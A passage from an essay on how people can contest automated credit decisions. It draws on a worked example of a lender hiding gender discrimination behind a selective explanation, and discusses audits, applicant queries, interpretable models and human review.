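| Alice, with only Bob's letter | Nothing about gender | Whether Bob had other explanations |
| Alice, if Bob let her query the model | That the model would have accepted her as a man, from one query | Whether this happens to other women |
| An examiner with black-box access | The same, and how often it happens across many applications | Whether Bob knew |
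| An examiner with grey-box access | How far gender moves the score, even when the decision stays the same | Whether Bob knew |
| An examiner with white-box access | How the model combines gender with the other inputs | Whether Bob knew |
| An examiner with outside-the-box access | That Bob's own rule favours the gender explanation, and perhaps that he saw it | How often gender changes decisions, unless she can also run the model |

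An examiner with only black-box access can expose the discrimination by changing the gender on individual applications, but she could miss it if she just compared approval rates. For example, the women who apply to Bob might earn more than the men, so that he approves 60% of each group while refusing some women who would have got loans as men.

Finding the fault would not by itself help Alice. Somebody would also have to identify the women it affected, tell them and reopen their cases.

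### Does an appeal need an explanation or a justification?

An explanation describes what led to a decision, and a justification gives reasons the decision is acceptable. "The model deducted 12 points for two missed payments" is an explanation. To justify the deduction, the bank would have to show that people with two missed payments default more often, that 12 points reflects the extra risk, and that it may lawfully use payment records.

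Huang and Grote associate justification with the use of a model as a whole. Experts can supply it through validation and audits, and the public needs assurance that they have done so. But someone contesting a decision is concerned with her own case and has to find the error herself. Vredenburgh thinks this person needs a justification too, because she cannot argue that a rule is wrong, or wrong for her, without knowing the reasons for it.

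The answer depends on the ground of appeal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards. A bank that accepts a certain level of risk would ideally lend whenever

p(x) > τ,

where x stands for the applicant's true details, p(x) is the probability that someone with those details repays, and τ is the lowest probability the bank accepts. The bank doesn't know p and may have the wrong details, so it lends whenever

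p̂(x̃) > τ,

where p̂ is its model's estimate and x̃ is what its records contain. The estimate may be poor, the records may be wrong, or x may leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues identify a kind of evidence for each problem.

| Evidence | Example | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect details | Both missed payments belong to someone else | An explanation of which entries mattered, and the recorded values |
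| Neglected evidence that would overturn the decision | She has signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month | The reason the bank considers current income, so that she can argue it doesn't apply to her |
| Conflicting models | An equally accurate and well-supported model would have approved her | Someone who can build and run other models |

The applicant is probably the only person with the evidence in the first two rows. Even an examiner with complete access to the bank's model and files would not learn about the new job from them. But an examiner is much better placed than the applicant to find conflicting models.

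It is debatable whether such a conflict should reverse a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender cannot defend relying on one model when equally well-supported models disagree. But a lender that approved every applicant favoured by at least one of those models would take on more risk than it intended. Sending the disputed cases to a loan officer would be a reasonable compromise.

Ordinary explanations provide weaker grounds for contesting a decision than they seem to. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This looks like a mistake in the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such a result can reveal one. But the mistake may be in how the model treats people who asked for £12,000, when she asked for £10,000. The bank could admit that mistake and still maintain that it was right to refuse her.

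Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to the lender's principles, but Alice's appeal is partly such an objection. She needs an explanation to learn that gender changed the result, and she can then demand that Bob justify using gender.

These arguments are theoretical and do not show how often explanations help people win appeals. A regulator could test this by giving volunteers invented loan files, some with errors, and randomly varying the letters that explain the refusals. If people found more errors with one kind of letter, that would be better evidence for using that kind than a high faithfulness score.

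### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that individuals can control algorithms by exercising a right to explanation. They compare it to online consent, where people tick a box to accept privacy terms that they cannot negotiate and seldom read. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. Those who understand one may still have no power to change anything.

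Edwards and Veale also suspected that explanations are least accurate for the people most likely to request them. Someone with an unusual working life is more likely to be surprised by a decision and ask for an explanation, but explanation methods that replace a complicated model with a simpler one tend to miss unusual cases. Edwards and Veale acknowledged that researchers had not tested this.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people usually have no such right, because explanations are unnecessary, impossible to obtain or a worse way of securing what matters. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.

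Such cases may not be rare in lending. A 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission found that about 5% of consumers had errors in a credit report that could make them pay more for loans or insurance. If a bank refuses 20,000 people a year and wrong data cause 1% of the refusals, it wrongly refuses 200 people. An examiner who could verify every entry in 300 randomly chosen refusals would expect to find only three of those 200 people.

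Cordasco and Véliz (2026) object that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation. They argue that when people must work out what makes a good decision as they go, requiring reliable and verifiable explanations makes their decisions less accurate. A university choosing a researcher for a new field might face this problem. They still think legality, fairness or trust can justify requiring a detailed explanation. The legal justification already applies to credit, since both EU and US law require lenders to give reasons.

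Vredenburgh proposes free experts and advocates to ease the burden on individuals. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices saying "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. An advocate could tell them, and would also see patterns across many cases that no single applicant could. Edwards and Veale's later paper, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), similarly calls for agencies that act on users' behalf, although Vredenburgh expects more from the explanation itself than they do.

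Sometimes an affected person needs only an explanation of the general rule. Australia's government used a program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work and was entitled to benefits. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing exactly how the program had handled their case.

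### Letting applicants test the model

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to try their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. Alice would have needed only one query. The applicant whose record wrongly listed missed payments could remove them and see that the bank would then have accepted her.

Limiting what the bank's tool reveals would protect the provider's secrets. If the tool returned scores, the refused applicant could work out the points formula in three queries by changing one input at a time. If it returned only "yes" or "no", it would reveal less but still answer the questions that matter most to her.

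Providers also worry that people will game the system. Edwards and Veale think this is often less likely or less harmful than providers assume. A borrower who pays off her debts to raise her score also becomes a safer borrower, and the bank can check documents to catch someone who lies about her income.

Bob could connect the tool to a model that ignores gender. Alice could not detect this, but an examiner could check that the tool and the lending decisions use the same model. With that audit, Alice could trust her own test.

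### Fixing the explanation procedure in advance

Bob could choose a convenient explanation because nobody had set a procedure for producing one. Hinns and colleagues want each sector to agree on a procedure, but whether that would help Alice depends on what the procedure requires. If it prohibited explanations that change the applicant's gender, because applicants can't act on them, Bob's letter would comply.

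A regulator could instead require two explanations. The first would cover only inputs the applicant can change, and would serve as advice. The second could cover any input, and would serve as a basis for appeal. Bob would have to put the gender explanation in the second.

The standard must also specify how extensively the provider has to search, because a program that stops early may miss the most revealing explanation. Hinns and colleagues recommend stating the limit as a number of evaluations or iterations instead of minutes, since a faster computer tests more alternatives in the same time. If the search involves chance, the standard could require providers to combine the results of several runs.

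An examiner could then rerun a sample of the letters. If Bob had altered 3% of them, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered letter.

### Is a readable model worth the cost?

If Bob published a simple points formula, Alice could see for herself that it favoured men. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator who wants to leave providers no discretion must require interpretable or otherwise constrained models instead of black-box ones. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* argues that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models, but accepts that more complex models tend to be more accurate.

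Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data are structured, as they are in lending. If many models predict about equally well, she reasons, at least one is likely to be simple. Developers can also see and correct mistakes in a readable model, which may make it more accurate. Her comparison with COMPAS supports her argument, but it does not show that every lender could do as well with a simple formula. A bank can find out for its own loans by building the best readable model it can and comparing it with its black-box model on the same borrowers.

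A readable model that is slightly less accurate may still lead to fewer wrong decisions if it helps people correct errors in their data. Suppose an opaque model makes 900 wrong decisions about 10,000 applicants and a readable one makes 950. If the readable model lets applicants find and correct the data errors behind 100 of those decisions, 850 remain wrong. The opaque model would still be better if few people checked their data, or if they could find the same errors without a readable model.

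People can also have grounds to appeal a decision made by a readable formula. The formula may use someone else's missed payments or leave out a signed job contract, so the affected person needs someone who can consider that evidence.

### Human review and audits after a complaint

Wachter and colleagues describe four ways to handle an appeal against an automated decision. A person could make a new decision without the model, or decide after considering both the model's assessment and the applicant's objections. A person could also check the data and processing before the system decides again, or the system could decide again without anyone checking. An explanation of the original decision makes little practical difference in the first case, but it can help the applicant find something to dispute in the other three.

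For the applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payments, correcting the file and rerunning the model would be enough. The applicant with a new job needs a reviewer who can consider evidence that the model has no input for. The reviewer should be able to overturn the refusal and should have to write down why she accepted or rejected the objection. The bank's usual review, in which officers overturned 3 of 20,000 refusals, would not be enough. If 5% of those 20,000 applicants appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the reviews would take 500 hours.

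Written reasons also matter to people when a decision goes against them. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren argue in *Lost in Translation* that giving someone reasons supports due process and acknowledges her as a person capable of acting on them. An examiner's certificate that the model works well on average does neither.

A complaint could also trigger an audit. The examiner would check the complainant's data against her documents, then rerun her application with characteristics such as gender changed. If the examiner found a fault, he would look for it in other cases and require the provider to justify its practice. Vredenburgh points out that American discrimination law already works somewhat like this. An employer whose hiring shows a troubling statistical pattern must justify its process, even if nobody can prove what motivated a particular rejection.

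Complaints from affected people would help examiners find rare faults by taking them directly to a case. If a fault affects one refusal in 1,000, a random sample of 300 refusals has only about a 26% chance of including an affected one.

But people complain only when they suspect something is wrong. Alice received a plausible letter, followed its advice and got her loan, so she had no reason to ask for an audit. Regulators would still need to examine refusals at random, including those that nobody has challenged.
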